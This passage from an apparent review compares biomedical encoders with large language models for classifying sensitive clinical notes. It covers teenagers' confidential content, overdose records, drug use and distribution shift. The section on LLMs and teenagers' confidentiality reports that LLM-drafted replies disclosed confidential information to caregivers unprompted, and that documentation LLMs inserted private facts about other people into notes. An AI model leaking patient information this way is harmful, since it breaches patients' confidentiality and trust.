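Two of the conditions, HIV and drug abuse, are typical sensitive subjects. The Claude and GPT models made no errors on HIV, but only 12 notes were positive. On drug abuse, they had F1 scores of about 77 and 76. The confidence intervals were wide, from roughly 51 to 90, because only nine notes were positive. The open Llama and Qwen families averaged 12 and 18 on drug abuse, but those averages include many very small models, so they are weak evidence of how the largest ones performed.

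The reference labels probably partly explain why no model scored above 72.5. A medical student labelled the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the MIMIC notes, with spot checks by a senior radiologist, but nobody labelled the same notes twice to measure agreement. Peptic ulcer disease appears in 4% of the NIH notes and 24% of the MIMIC notes. The patients surely differ, but the two labellers may also have applied different standards. The prompt also did not specify whether past conditions counted.

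Mukherjee and colleagues tested no encoder, so it is unclear from their study whether BioBERT or a newer encoder would have done better. The best F1 on the Phenotype notes, 60.8 from the large BioClinical ModernBERT, is not directly comparable with their results because the conditions, labels and averaging differ. The LLMs they tested are also old for a paper from late 2026, with the newest Claude model among them dating from October 2024.

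### Comparisons with newer LLMs

Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, repeated most of Chen and colleagues' benchmark with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both models scored 0.79 on classifying drug interactions, level with the best fine-tuned system, whereas GPT-4 had scored 0.33 with five examples. GPT-5 scored 0.69 on marking disease names, against 0.91 for the fine-tuned system. Marking names requires the exact start and end of each phrase, and instructed LLMs often get these slightly wrong. Sorting whole notes does not require this precision, so the disease-name result is a poor predictor of how well LLMs would screen records.

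Four other studies compare encoders with LLMs on text closer to what patients or clinicians write:

- Ali, Ahmed and Azim (2026), in *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives*, used patients' own short descriptions of their symptoms to predict which of five specialties they needed. They had 2,184 training examples and 546 test examples, and tested five LLMs in August 2026, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.
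- Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, sorted Reddit posts by the mental health forum they came from, with 29,558 training posts for the encoders.
- Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ClinicRealm*, predicted death in hospital and readmission within 30 days from MIMIC-IV notes. Their updated results include models from early 2025.
- Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, marked medical details in Japanese case reports with two BERT models and nine open LLMs.

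| Study and measure | Best word-count model | Best encoder | Best instructed LLM | Best fine-tuned LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues, accuracy | 85.0 | 86.3 | 90.3 | not tested |
| Huynh and Pham, F1 for anxiety | below 84.6 | 83.1 | 84.6 | below 84.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues, AUROC for readmission | not tested | 76.0 | 87.6 | 77.8 |
| Han and colleagues, F1 | not tested | 84.1 | 33.7 | 91.4 |

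On the three classification tasks, an LLM with no training examples did at least as well as the best encoder, though the margins varied widely. In the Bangla study, the best LLM led by four points, or 22 patients, and a paired test found no significant difference between the encoder and the weakest of the five LLMs. The same study found no significant difference between the encoder and a word-count model that trains in seconds, so a hospital with short texts should try a word-count model before anything larger.

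The readmission gap is much larger, but part of it may be because the LLMs could read whole notes, whereas GatorTron, the best encoder on both death and readmission, takes in at most 512 tokens. On predicting death, the best LLM had an AUROC of 97.6 and GatorTron 91.5. The two approaches were level on the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on how well a model picks out the few patients who died. BioBERT's AUROC for death was 75.9 after fine-tuning, below plain BERT's 81.0, though both figures are uncertain by five points or more. These results concern forecasting, which is a different skill from recognising that a note mentions an overdose.

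Huynh and Pham's results are the most relevant to sensitive subjects. In their data, 69% of the posts from the anxiety forum contain the word "anxiety" or a variant, so a classifier can do well by spotting that word. When they deleted such words, scores fell by 8.6 to 25.4 points. The instructed frontier LLM lost the least, and a small LLM fine-tuned with LoRA lost the most, even more than a word-count model. Fine-tuning can teach a model shortcuts like those in MedNLI, whereas an instructed model is given no training examples. These losses matter for records where a clinician has described a problem without naming it.

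Prompted LLMs performed poorly in the Japanese study, scoring 33.7 on its fine-grained scheme, and enforcing the output format did not fix this. After fine-tuning, all eight LLMs with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT models.

A fine-tuned biomedical encoder is no longer generally the most accurate classifier available, although that was a reasonable assumption in 2023. When a hospital has few labels or long notes, a current LLM with good instructions is now the better default for deciding whether a note mentions something. With thousands of labels and short texts, a fine-tuned encoder comes within a few points of the LLM. With labels and powerful hardware, a fine-tuned LLM may outperform both. None of these comparisons includes BioClinical ModernBERT or another recent long-context clinical encoder, so the best encoders may be closer to current LLMs than they appear in the table.

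### Labels, cost and local running

Encoders are clearly smaller and faster than large language models (LLMs). Taylor, Ghose and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency at Scale*, measured 0.4 GB of graphics memory for BERT and 12.4 GB for Llama 2 7B at reduced precision. Llama 2 also needed 76 times as much computation for the same text. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.3 70B would need about 140 GB, and therefore several data-centre graphics cards. In *Domain-specific versus general large language models*, LLMs ran 23 to 95 times slower than an encoder. Yuan and colleagues classified 10,000 prescribing reasons in 1.2 seconds with boosted trees, 83 seconds with Bio+Clinical BERT on one graphics card, and about 3,000 seconds with GPT models over the internet.

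A large model from an outside provider need not be expensive, however. The 1.34 million notes in the Columbus children's hospital study would total about 2.7 billion tokens at 2,000 tokens each. At the GPT-5 price that Hou and colleagues report, $1.25 per million input tokens, reading them all once would cost about $3,400, plus the cost of the answers. Asking 29 separate questions about each note, as in the NIH study, would raise this to nearly $100,000, so it is cheaper to ask all the questions in one prompt.

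Labelling text can take many hours of physicians' time. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* describes a set of 1,280 patient messages, each labelled by three physicians. If each reading took two minutes, the set would take 128 hours, and whole notes would take longer. In the Oxford study, performance rose clearly up to about 1,000 labelled texts and only slightly after that. Some tasks need fewer. In *MedSlice*, small LLMs fine-tuned on fewer than 500 notes beat proprietary models at splitting notes into sections. A hospital that gives a model instructions instead of training it doesn't need these training labels, but it still needs labelled notes to test the result.

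A few hospitals consider pretraining their own clinical model, which makes sense only at a large scale. Training a model with P parameters on T tokens takes about 6PT arithmetic operations, and running it takes about 2PT. A small specialised model with P_s parameters, pretrained on T_p tokens, therefore repays its pretraining cost against a larger general model with P_g parameters after

T = 3 P_s T_p / (P_g − P_s)

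tokens of use. For a 770-million-parameter model pretrained on 38 billion tokens and a general model with 3 billion parameters, this gives about 39 billion tokens. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* puts the annual output of the University of Florida's health system at about 15 billion, so a single task would take over two and a half years to repay the cost. Hospitals that download BioBERT or one of its successors avoid this cost altogether.

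Running a model locally keeps records inside the hospital, and the model changes only when the hospital changes it. Ali and colleagues warn that nobody can exactly repeat their LLM results, because providers update models without notice. They also sent patients' descriptions, with names removed, to five outside companies, and acknowledge that it is unclear whether they had the authority to do so. Hospitals can now run open LLMs locally as well as encoders, but choosing a local model can still reduce accuracy. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, a study of radiology reports, the open LLMs did worse than GPT-5.3 Chat. Fine-tuning can more than make up for a small model's size, however. In *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, small fine-tuned LLMs assigned billing codes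 to a difficult sample of radiology reports with an F1 of 70.3, against 58.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with examples in its prompt.

### LLMs that label training data for encoders

A hospital can combine the two approaches by having an LLM label several thousand notes and then fine-tuning an encoder on those labels. This is a form of *knowledge distillation*, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's answers. The hospital pays for the LLM once, and the encoder then processes every new note quickly on local hardware. If the records must stay on site, a large open model can label them there overnight, when speed matters less.

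The encoder also learns the LLM's mistakes, especially consistent ones, since random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed a third of the conditions in the NIH study. If it missed them because it always overlooks certain wordings, an encoder trained on its labels would learn to treat those wordings as harmless. People have to label the test set, because an encoder tested against the same LLM's labels would score well for repeating the LLM's mistakes.

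LLM labels are most useful for rare subjects. If one note in 200 mentions a subject, a reviewer has to read about 10,000 notes to find 50 examples. If an LLM flags notes and half of them do mention the subject, the reviewer has to read only about 100. However, those 50 examples will all be of kinds the LLM can recognise, so the reviewer also needs to read a random sample of the notes it did not flag.

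## Results on mental health, substance use and other sensitive records

Most tests so far concern diagnoses, prescriptions or billing codes, and fewer cover the subjects that make a record sensitive. Only one thorough study has tested classifiers at identifying confidential notes, and it did not use an encoder. Encoders have scored from 0.28 to 0.998 at finding a sensitive fact in a record, such as which drugs a patient takes.

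### Confidential content in teenagers' notes

US rules require hospitals to release most notes electronically, and parents can often read their teenager's released notes. Bedgood, Rabbani and colleagues (2023), in *The Prevalence of Confidential Content in Adolescent Progress Notes*, measured how much confidential material such a release would expose at Stanford Children's Health in California. They randomly sampled 1,200 outpatient notes written between 2016 and 2019 for patients aged 12 to 17. Five physicians marked passages on mental health, drugs and alcohol, or sexual and reproductive health, following a flowchart that an expert panel had based on California law. A second physician read 20% of the notes, and the team counted a note as confidential if either reader had marked anything.

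The physicians found confidential content in 255 notes (21%). Mental health came up in 145 of them, drugs and alcohol in 98, and sexual and reproductive health in 78. Gynaecology had the highest share of confidential notes, at 67%, compared with 51% in endocrinology.

The physicians often disagreed, although they had all trained on the same flowchart. *Kappa* measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

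where A is the share of notes on which reviewers agree and E is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.67 for sexual and reproductive health, 0.64 for drugs and alcohol, and only 0.21 for mental health. For whether a note contained anything confidential at all, it was 0.50. If every reviewer flags the same share p of notes, the chance that a second reviewer flags a note that the first has flagged is p + κ(1 − p). At Stanford, this works out at about 60% for any confidential content and 31% for mental health. Reviewers disagreed, for example, about whether a parent's own worry about mental illness counted, and whether a description of the patient's mood in the physical examination did.

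Rabbani, Bedgood and colleagues (2023), in *A Natural Language Processing Model to Identify Confidential Content*, trained two logistic regression classifiers on these labels, both using TF-IDF word counts. The simpler one scores the whole note. The other cuts the note into pieces of 10 tokens, scores each piece, and summarises the scores with 11 numbers: the lowest, the highest and every tenth percentile in between. A second logistic regression turns those numbers into a score for the note. Unlike maximum pooling, this lets several pieces with fairly high scores jointly raise the note's score.

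The team trained on 80% of the notes and tested on the other 240, then on another 240 from May 2022, which the same five physicians labelled. Recall, specificity and precision are for a threshold of 0.5.

| Classifier | Test notes | AUROC | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole note | 2016–2019 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Whole note | May 2022 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
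| 10-token pieces | 2016–2019 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 10-token pieces | May 2022 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The better classifier missed about 25 of the 53 confidential notes from 2022, despite an AUROC of 0.88. With so few confidential notes, its true recall could plausibly be between 40% and 66%. If the hospital had released every note the classifier did not flag, about one in eight would have contained confidential content. The paper reports F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.67 for this classifier, but the precision and recall in the table give 0.68 and 0.56, so the published scores must come from a different threshold.

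A second trained physician would have flagged only about 60% of the notes that the first flagged, which is close to the classifier's recall. Part of the shortfall in recall therefore probably comes from inconsistent labels, which a better model could not fix.

It is hard to predict how much an encoder would improve on word counts. Its main advantage is that it takes account of word order, so it can distinguish "denies drug use" from "reports drug use". But the Stanford flowchart counts both as confidential, so confusing them would not cause an error. The 10-token pieces worked better than whole notes, which suggests that a short stretch of text is usually enough to recognise confidential content. If so, BioBERT's 512-token limit would matter little, as long as the software split each note into windows and processed every window.

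Stanford also tried the classifier in practice, on 264 notes that 15 clinicians in one specialty clinic wrote about teenagers in July 2022. It flagged 60 notes, 29 of them by one clinician. A reviewer read that clinician's 20 highest-scoring notes, with the most suspicious passages highlighted, and found that an automatic phrase was copying patients' tobacco history into them. Correcting a phrase like this could prevent many disclosures at once, so the classifier was useful despite its low recall.

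The pilot provides little evidence of how many confidential notes the classifier missed, because nobody systematically read the unflagged ones. Rabbani and colleagues estimate that reviewers would find confidential notes six times as fast with the classifier. A threefold gain is fairly well supported, since about 60% of flagged notes are confidential, compared with about 20% of random ones. The remaining factor of two comes from assuming that highlighting doubles reading speed, which they did not measure. They say the classifier is not accurate enough to work without a human reviewer.

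### Large language models and teenagers' confidentiality

The same group then tested GPT-3.5 in *Evaluation of a Large Language Model to Identify Confidential Content* (Rabbani, Brown and colleagues, 2023). They gave it definitions and examples of confidential content and asked it about 300 Stanford notes, 91 of them confidential. It flagged 88 of the confidential notes (97%) but also 172 of the 209 others. Its precision was 34%, barely better than the 30% from flagging every note.

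GPT-3.5 also had to quote the confidential words. The team checked 306 of its excerpts, all from notes that did contain confidential content. Only 40 accurately reproduced text from the note, and only 22 identified the confidential content, so a reviewer could not have relied on them to find the right passage. In the journal version, Rabbani, Brown and colleagues (2024) list the subjectivity of the labels and the use of a single hospital as limitations.

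GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its result is poor evidence about current LLMs. No published study appears to have since tested a newer LLM, or any biomedical encoder, on confidential content in teenagers' notes, so a hospital that wants to use BioBERT for this would have to test it itself.

LLMs have done better on a related question with a more definite answer. *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access* (Liang, Vedak and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an LLM could tell if a parent or guardian had written a message sent from a teenager's account. The LLM recognised 98.1% of the guardians' messages and 88.4% of the teenagers', according to HealthDay's *AI Can Identify Guardian Authorship of Messages in Teen Patient Portal*. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that guardians directly use 64% to 76% of teenagers' accounts, so releasing a note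 only to the teenager's account is weak protection, even if a classifier has sorted the notes perfectly.

LLMs can also disclose sensitive information themselves. Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies but also broke confidentiality* (2024) reports that when an LLM drafted replies to 300 messages sent through teenagers' portal accounts at Stanford, two drafts disclosed confidential information to a caregiver unprompted. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* tested LLMs that write visit notes from recorded conversations. All of them included private facts about other people in the notes, and instructing them to protect privacy made this less frequent but did not stop it. Hospitals that adopt such tools may have more sensitive material to screen for, in places where a clinician would not have written it.

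### Drugs in overdose death records

The best result for a biomedical encoder on a sensitive subject comes from death records. US coroners and medical examiners describe the cause of death in a few words, which officials later convert into ICD codes. The conversion is slow and loses detail. For example, fentanyl has the same code as buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction.

Funnell, Petousis and colleagues (2026), in *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance*, collected 35,433 records from 2020 across ten US jurisdictions. Four team members read them and marked which of nine drug categories had contributed to each death. The median record was seven words long, and 75% involved no drug. The team used 60% of the records for training, 20% for the internal test, and a separate set of 3,335 records from October 2023 to April 2024 for the external test. BioClinicalBERT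 did best among the encoders in the Oxford prescribing study, where it was called Bio+Clinical BERT. Scores are macro F1.

| Classifier | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler models using medical concept codes | 0.930 | not reported |
| BERT | 0.996 | 0.723 |
| BioClinicalBERT | 0.998 | 0.966 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0.994 | 0.959 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, fine-tuned | 0.984 | 0.968 |

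General and specialised BERT perform almost equally on the internal test, but general BERT falls 24 points behind on the later records. Funnell and colleagues take this gap, the largest of its kind in the studies here, as evidence for specialised pretraining.

The size of the gap is somewhat suspect, because failing on one or two categories is enough to produce it. If BERT scored 0.93 on seven categories and zero on the other two, its macro F1 would be 0.72. The gap is much smaller when measured by the share of records with every label right, 88.4% versus 96.4%. BERT also almost failed on one category in Oxford while the specialised encoder did not, so specialised pretraining may well protect against such failures. But, as in Oxford, an unlucky fine-tuning run may explain part of the gap.

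The external test set also includes records from Cook County and Los Angeles County, which supplied 77% of the original records. It is therefore a better test of whether the classifiers keep working on records from a few years later than of whether they work in a new place.

New drugs are the main problem with later records. BioClinicalBERT made mistakes on 116 external records, and 84 of these involved the "others" category, where it usually missed a drug with an unfamiliar name. It also missed records that mentioned drugs only in general terms, such as "DRUG(S) TOXICITY". Some of its apparent errors on the original records were errors in the labels. For example, BioClinicalBERT correctly classified a death that a human reader had marked as caused by prescription opioids because the text mentioned OxyContin. The person had used OxyContin in the past but died of a brain injury.

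The fine-tuned Qwen model matched BioClinicalBERT on the external test. About 2,000 training examples, a tenth of what the encoders had, were enough for most of the LLMs. But BioClinicalBERT needs much less computing power, and it classified 7,088 records in nine seconds. This matters to a coroner's office with little computing equipment, which is also why the team tested no LLM with more than 8 billion parameters.

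### Drug use in hospital notes

A seven-word record that names the drug is about the easiest kind of medical text to classify. In *Enhancing substance use detection in clinical notes with large language models*, an overlapping team, Harel-Canada, Salimian and colleagues (2025), tried a harder version of the task, with very different results for encoders. They searched MIMIC discharge summaries for drug-related keywords and had five trained annotators mark drug use in 1,151 of them. They split these notes into sentences, averaging 17 words, and gave each sentence up to eight labels: five kinds of drug, including cannabis, plus misuse of prescription opioids, injection and any drug use. They used 804 sentences for training and 6,443 for testing.

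The table shows F1 scores for three of the labels and for all eight together. The ClinicalBERT in the table is a different model from Alsentzer's, which scored 0.279 overall.

| Model | Any drug use | Heroin | Cocaine | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT, fine-tuned | 0.946 | 0.771 | 0.480 | 0.276 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.482 | 0.295 |
| ClinicalBERT, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.844 | 0.477 | 0.308 |
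| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed | 0.907 | 0.874 | 0.959 | 0.706 |
| GPT-4o, instructed | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.885 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 0.976 | 0.943 | 0.994 | 0.917 |

The encoders evidently learned never to use the labels for cocaine, methamphetamine and benzodiazepines, and the resulting F1 of zero for "yes" on each lowers their overall scores in the last column. The scores for single labels appear to average the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no". Cocaine use is present in 528 of the test sentences, so a program that always answered "no" would score 0.479 on cocaine, almost exactly what the encoders got. The same is true of methamphetamine and benzodiazepines. Judged by the overall score alone, BioBERT would seem useless for this task and specialised pretraining would seem to make no consistent difference, since ClinicalBERT scored slightly above BERT and BioBERT slightly below it.

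The models probably had too little training for the rarer labels. The training set has 65 sentences about cocaine, 26 about benzodiazepines and 9 about methamphetamine. But cocaine should be easy to detect, because a keyword search would find most mentions of it, so failing on 65 examples suggests that the fine-tuning was too short or used poor settings. The same type of encoder distinguished these drugs almost perfectly with more than 20,000 labelled death records.

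BioBERT scored 0.946 at detecting whether a sentence mentions drug use at all, better than an instructed 8-billion-parameter Llama and three points below the best model. This task is closer to what a hospital needs when it screens notes before release. Encoders such as BioBERT took about 0.002 seconds per sentence, while the LLMs took 0.3 to 20 seconds. For an average note of 239 sentences, an encoder would take about half a second and an LLM between about one and 80 minutes. A hospital could therefore use an encoder to find the sentences about drugs and an LLM to interpret them.

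However, all of these scores come from a test set in which about half of the sentences mention drug use, compared with only 1.4% in the annotated notes. At that lower rate, about a third of the sentences flagged by a classifier with the best model's average recall (96%) and specificity (99.3%) would be false positives. Because of the initial keyword search, the test set also contains few notes in which clinicians described drug use in unexpected words, so recall on such notes could be lower.

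The fine-tuned Llama 70B wrongly labelled 126 sentences as heroin use because they mentioned injecting drugs, and 103 as misuse of prescribed opioids without evidence. It labelled five as injecting drug use because they mentioned hepatitis C. The labels also do not separate current use from use that ended years ago. A hospital that copied this output into medical records could give patients a false and damaging history.

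### Mental illness, HIV and suicide

Simple rules can work well for identifying notes about mental illness and substance use. In *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes to Identify Mental Illness*, Ridgway, Uvin and colleagues (2021) searched 13,905 notes on 778 patients at an HIV clinic in Chicago, using short lists of words such as "depression", "bipolar" and "heroin" and a program that discards negated mentions. Reviewers checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged notes for each subject. The rules had a precision of 98% for mental illness and 92% for substance use, and 98% of the unflagged notes were correct for both subjects.

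The rules performed less well when the results were counted by patient. They found substance use in 141 patients, but the coded parts of the record showed it in another 76, so the rules found only 65% of the patients known from either source. This was partly because the word list did not include marijuana or methamphetamine, which the coded fields covered. For mental illness, the rules found 87%. An encoder might have recognised more wordings, but Ridgway and colleagues did not test one. A hospital should at least check whether its encoder performs better than a list of this kind.

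Every patient in the study had HIV, so it also did not test finding HIV in notes. The NIH comparison of LLMs had too few HIV-positive notes to test this either.

Studies of suicide risk often use text that people write outside healthcare instead of patient records. *Comparative analysis of BERT-based and generative large language models* (de Oliveira, Bessa and Teles, 2024) compared three BERT models with three chatbots on Brazilian Portuguese sentences that psychologists had labelled for suicidal ideation. The test set had only 100 sentences, so a score of 90% would be uncertain by about six points either way. People describing their own thoughts also write very differently from a clinician noting "SI, no plan". The Danish coding study is more relevant because it used real hospital records, and its encoder missed most suicide-related cases at the usual threshold.

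Clinicians often record the severity of an addiction only in free text, because diagnosis codes are too coarse for it. Mahbub, Dams and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding substance use disorder severity from clinical notes*, used an LLM to extract severity from that text. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a review, reports that their LLM outperformed keyword and code-based methods. It also warns that most work on detecting substance use early relies on old records or simulated questions, and that few studies have checked whether screening with an LLM helps patients.

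### Why sensitive records are hard to label

Every convenient source of labels for training a classifier on sensitive subjects has serious gaps. Diagnosis codes are the easiest to obtain. In the MIMIC study, only 59% of the patients whose notes described drug use had a matching code, and for cannabis the figure was 24%. In the Chicago clinic, 59% of the patients with mental illness in their notes also had it recorded in a coded field. A classifier trained on such codes would learn to treat many notes describing drug use or depression as negative examples.

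Some hospitals have a separate note type for confidential matters, but clinicians do not use it consistently, so using note type as the label instead would introduce errors. *Improving Confidential Care Utilizing Electronic Health Record Modifications* describes a project to improve the use of "adolescent sensitive notes" at one hospital. The share of these notes containing material that did not belong there fell from 90.7% before the project to 54.9% afterwards. Clinicians also put confidential material in ordinary notes. Stanford introduced a confidential note type for teenagers in 2020, yet 22% of its ordinary notes from May 2022 had confidential content.

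Expert annotators can avoid these problems, but they can label only what the notes contain. Clinicians leave out some details. Some hospitals also lock psychiatric notes away from other staff, according to studies that Kariotis and colleagues reviewed, so notes exported for training may lack the most sensitive material. *Self-reported and documented substance use among adolescents in the pediatric hospital* surveyed 306 patients aged 14 to 18 at two hospitals and compared their answers with their records. Only 11% had any substance use documented, and the records agreed with the patients' reports in 9% of cases for alcohol and 18% for marijuana, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Substance use among hospitalized adolescents infrequently documented in electronic health record* (2020). A classifier could match every label made from these notes and still miss most of the teenagers who drink.

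The Stanford team counted denials, such as "denies sexual activity", as confidential. This makes sense because if a hospital released every note with a denial and withheld the others, a parent could guess what a missing note contained. But Bedgood and colleagues acknowledge that others may not consider denials legally confidential. In their sample, 38% of the confidential notes had no confidential content except denials. Excluding these notes from the definition would lower the share of confidential notes from 21% to 13%. If the classifier detected denial-only notes as well as it detected other confidential notes, this change alone would also lower its precision on the 2022 notes from 60% to about 37%.

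Because of denials, a hospital also cannot reuse a classifier built for another purpose. Developers train a drug-use classifier to label "denies drug use" as negative, because the patient does not use drugs. If the hospital used it to choose which notes parents could see, the classifier would clear for release the sentences that the Stanford rules protect, and a classifier that detected drug use more accurately would clear more of them.

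The labels also depend on state law. In California, patients aged 12 and over can generally consent to mental health, substance use and reproductive health care without their parents, and the Stanford labels reflect this. Divorce and family conflict do not count as sensitive, however private the conversation was. A hospital in a state with different rules would need new labels, even if its notes closely resembled Stanford's.

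Patients may have a different view of which information is sensitive. *Physicians' Perspectives on HL7 Information Policy Sensitive Value Set* lists disabilities, genetic diseases, violence and social circumstances among the information that patients have wanted to restrict. In interviews for *Advice for Improving the Experience of Web-Based Patient Portals*, some teenagers and caregivers wanted clinicians to agree with each teenager on what to leave out of the notes, depending on the teenager's wishes and relationship with the caregiver. Two identical sentences could then need different labels, and a classifier that uses only the text would mislabel one of them.

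## Whether accuracy holds for other hospitals, wordings and patient groups

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the text developers used to train and test a classifier and the text it receives in use. Three kinds matter for health records, and each needs its own test because passing one is little evidence of passing the others. Notes may come from another hospital or a later year, which developers can test for by running the finished classifier on notes from an institution that supplied no training data (*external validation*) or on notes written after the training period. Clinicians may word the same fact differently, which developers can test for by editing notes in known ways and checking that the label changes only when it should. The classifier may also work less well for some groups of patients, which developers can detect only by scoring each group separately.

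### Another hospital or a later year

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers Model*, built a BERT model to assign injury codes to patients at Daping Hospital in Chongqing, China. It was a small custom model for Chinese text, not a version of BioBERT. They trained it on 10,827 patients registered up to the end of 2022, then tested it on 2,389 later patients at the same hospital and 244 patients at another centre in the city. Accuracy fell from 89.7% at Daping to 71.3% at the second centre, and macro F1 fell from 84.3 to 68.0.

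The share of wrong codes almost tripled at the second centre, from 10.3% to 28.7%, though Tang and colleagues call this a slight decrease in accuracy and conclude that the model generalises strongly. With only 244 patients there, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 77%, but even 77% would be a large fall from 89.7%. They also tested none of the rival models there. A decision tree, which is much simpler, was less than five percentage points behind the BERT model at the first centre, so it could easily be ahead at the second if its accuracy fell less.

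The second centre's patients date from September and October 2023, within the period of the in-house test, so the passage of time does not explain the fall in accuracy. The mix of injuries did differ, with traffic crashes accounting for 44% of patients at the second centre and 17% in the in-house test. If the model made errors twice as often on crash patients as on others, this difference would lower its accuracy only to about 87%. It could explain nearly the whole fall only if almost all the in-house errors were on crash patients. Most of the fall therefore probably comes from something else, such as differences in how doctors at the two centres describe injuries or choose codes.

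BioBERT lost accuracy when tested on a different collection of papers from the one it was trained on. Zhou, Lokker and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Benchmarking Transformer Models for Multiclass Classification of Clinical Research Papers*, trained BioBERT and other encoders on 129,904 titles and abstracts to separate original studies, reviews, guidelines and non-experimental papers. They then tested the encoders on 48,044 papers from an older collection, begun in 2000, which has no guidelines category. On the three shared categories, BioBERT's macro F1 fell from 94.0 to 81.7. The best versions of PubMedBERT scored only slightly higher on the older collection, at 82.4 and 82.6.

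Most of BioBERT's loss was on reviews, where its F1 fell from 96.2 to 65.5. Reviews made up 25% of the original test set but only 6% of the older collection, and precision falls when a category is rarer. If precision and recall on reviews were equal in the original test, the change in frequency alone would lower F1 to about 90. The remaining 24 points must have other causes. Zhou and colleagues suggest differences in the classification criteria and changes since 2000 in how researchers write papers.

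Two further studies tested language models outside the setting that supplied their training examples:

- Ma, Achiche and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-based triage to identify antiretroviral therapy adherence barriers*, classified sentences written or spoken by people with HIV. One task was to identify what kept a person from taking their medication, and the other was to rate the risk of missed doses. The outside test used posts from online forums and messages to an information service in Quebec.
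- *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* fine-tuned Mistral, an open LLM, to find other illnesses in the records of patients at a sleep clinic in Bern. The outside test used 250 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV.

Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports*, tested a way to prepare encoders for a second hospital. They fine-tuned BioBERT and seven other encoders to label brain scan reports from one London hospital as normal or abnormal, after continuing the encoders' pretraining on unlabelled reports from both hospitals. They then tested the encoders at both hospitals using balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity.

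| Study and task | Model | Measure | In-house | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, injury codes | Custom BERT | Accuracy | 89.7 | 71.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues, types of paper | BioBERT | Macro F1 | 94.0 | 81.7 |
| Ma and colleagues, barriers to treatment | Flan-T5-xl | Macro F1 | 83 | 71 |
| Ma and colleagues, risk of missed doses | Flan-T5-large | Macro F1 | 79 | 57 |
| Bern sleep clinic, other illnesses | Mistral 24B | Macro F1 | 92 | 88 |
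| Agarwal and colleagues, abnormal brain scans | Eight adapted encoders | Balanced accuracy | 97.0 | 95.5 |

A classifier can stay accurate in a new place. In the Oxford prescribing study by Yuan and colleagues, Bio+Clinical BERT did as well in Banbury as in Oxford. Results on later records also vary. The Stanford confidentiality classifier lost a little recall, while in the overdose-death study BioClinicalBERT fell by three points and plain BERT by 27.

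The HIV result is the most relevant to sensitive records and one of the worst. Part of the fall may come from an in-house score that was too high. Ma and colleagues split individual sentences at random into training and test sets, so sentences from the same interview could be in both. The risk labels are also hard to apply to a forum post, because they depend on how many doses a person is likely to miss in a month. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned BioBERT and BioClinicalBERT, but the general-purpose Flan-T5 models did significantly better than the clinical models on the in-house test.

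In the London test, the same two neuroradiologists labelled the reports from both hospitals, using criteria they had refined over five rounds with an expert panel, so the labels were consistent. A hospital that adopts someone else's classifier rarely has this advantage, because its own staff may define "sensitive" differently.

Differences in label definitions can sharply lower a model's score even when it reads the text correctly. *SHIELD* (2026) presents a dataset for training models to find names, dates and other identifying details in notes. When its developers tested their models on the older i2b2 notes, every model scored near zero on ages because the two datasets define the age label differently.

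### Templates and local abbreviations

A classifier can also learn to rely on wording specific to the hospital that supplied its training notes. Suppose 80% of a hospital's sensitive notes contain the template line "Discussed limits of confidentiality". If the classifier finds all of these notes and half of the other sensitive notes, its recall is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. At a hospital whose template lacks the line, its recall would be 50%. Testing on the first hospital's own notes cannot reveal this problem, because they use the same template as the training notes.

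Abbreviations cause a similar problem. Clinicians use "SA" for suicide attempt, substance abuse and sexual assault, among other things. If almost every "SA" in the training notes means suicide attempt, the model can score well without using the surrounding words to decide between meanings. It would then mislabel notes from a hospital where "SA" usually means substance abuse.

The Bern researchers suspect that their own model has learned a pattern of this kind. Doctors at their hospital often list a stroke patient's other illnesses together in a section on risk factors, or within a longer description, instead of as separate diagnoses, so the model may rely on finding illnesses grouped in this way. The four-point drop on MIMIC-IV is consistent with this, but it could equally come from other differences between a Swiss sleep clinic and a Boston hospital.

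*Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift* (2026) provides more direct evidence that hospital-specific signals reduce accuracy at other hospitals. It measured how well a simple classifier could identify the hospital from the vectors a model computed for its patients, then trained a model to make this identification harder. The new model's AUROC at a hospital left out of training was 2.3 points higher than that of a model trained in the standard way, with no loss at the training hospitals. Pretraining on masked data, the approach behind BERT, gave no such advantage despite using more data. Only one hospital was left out, so the size of the gain at others is uncertain.

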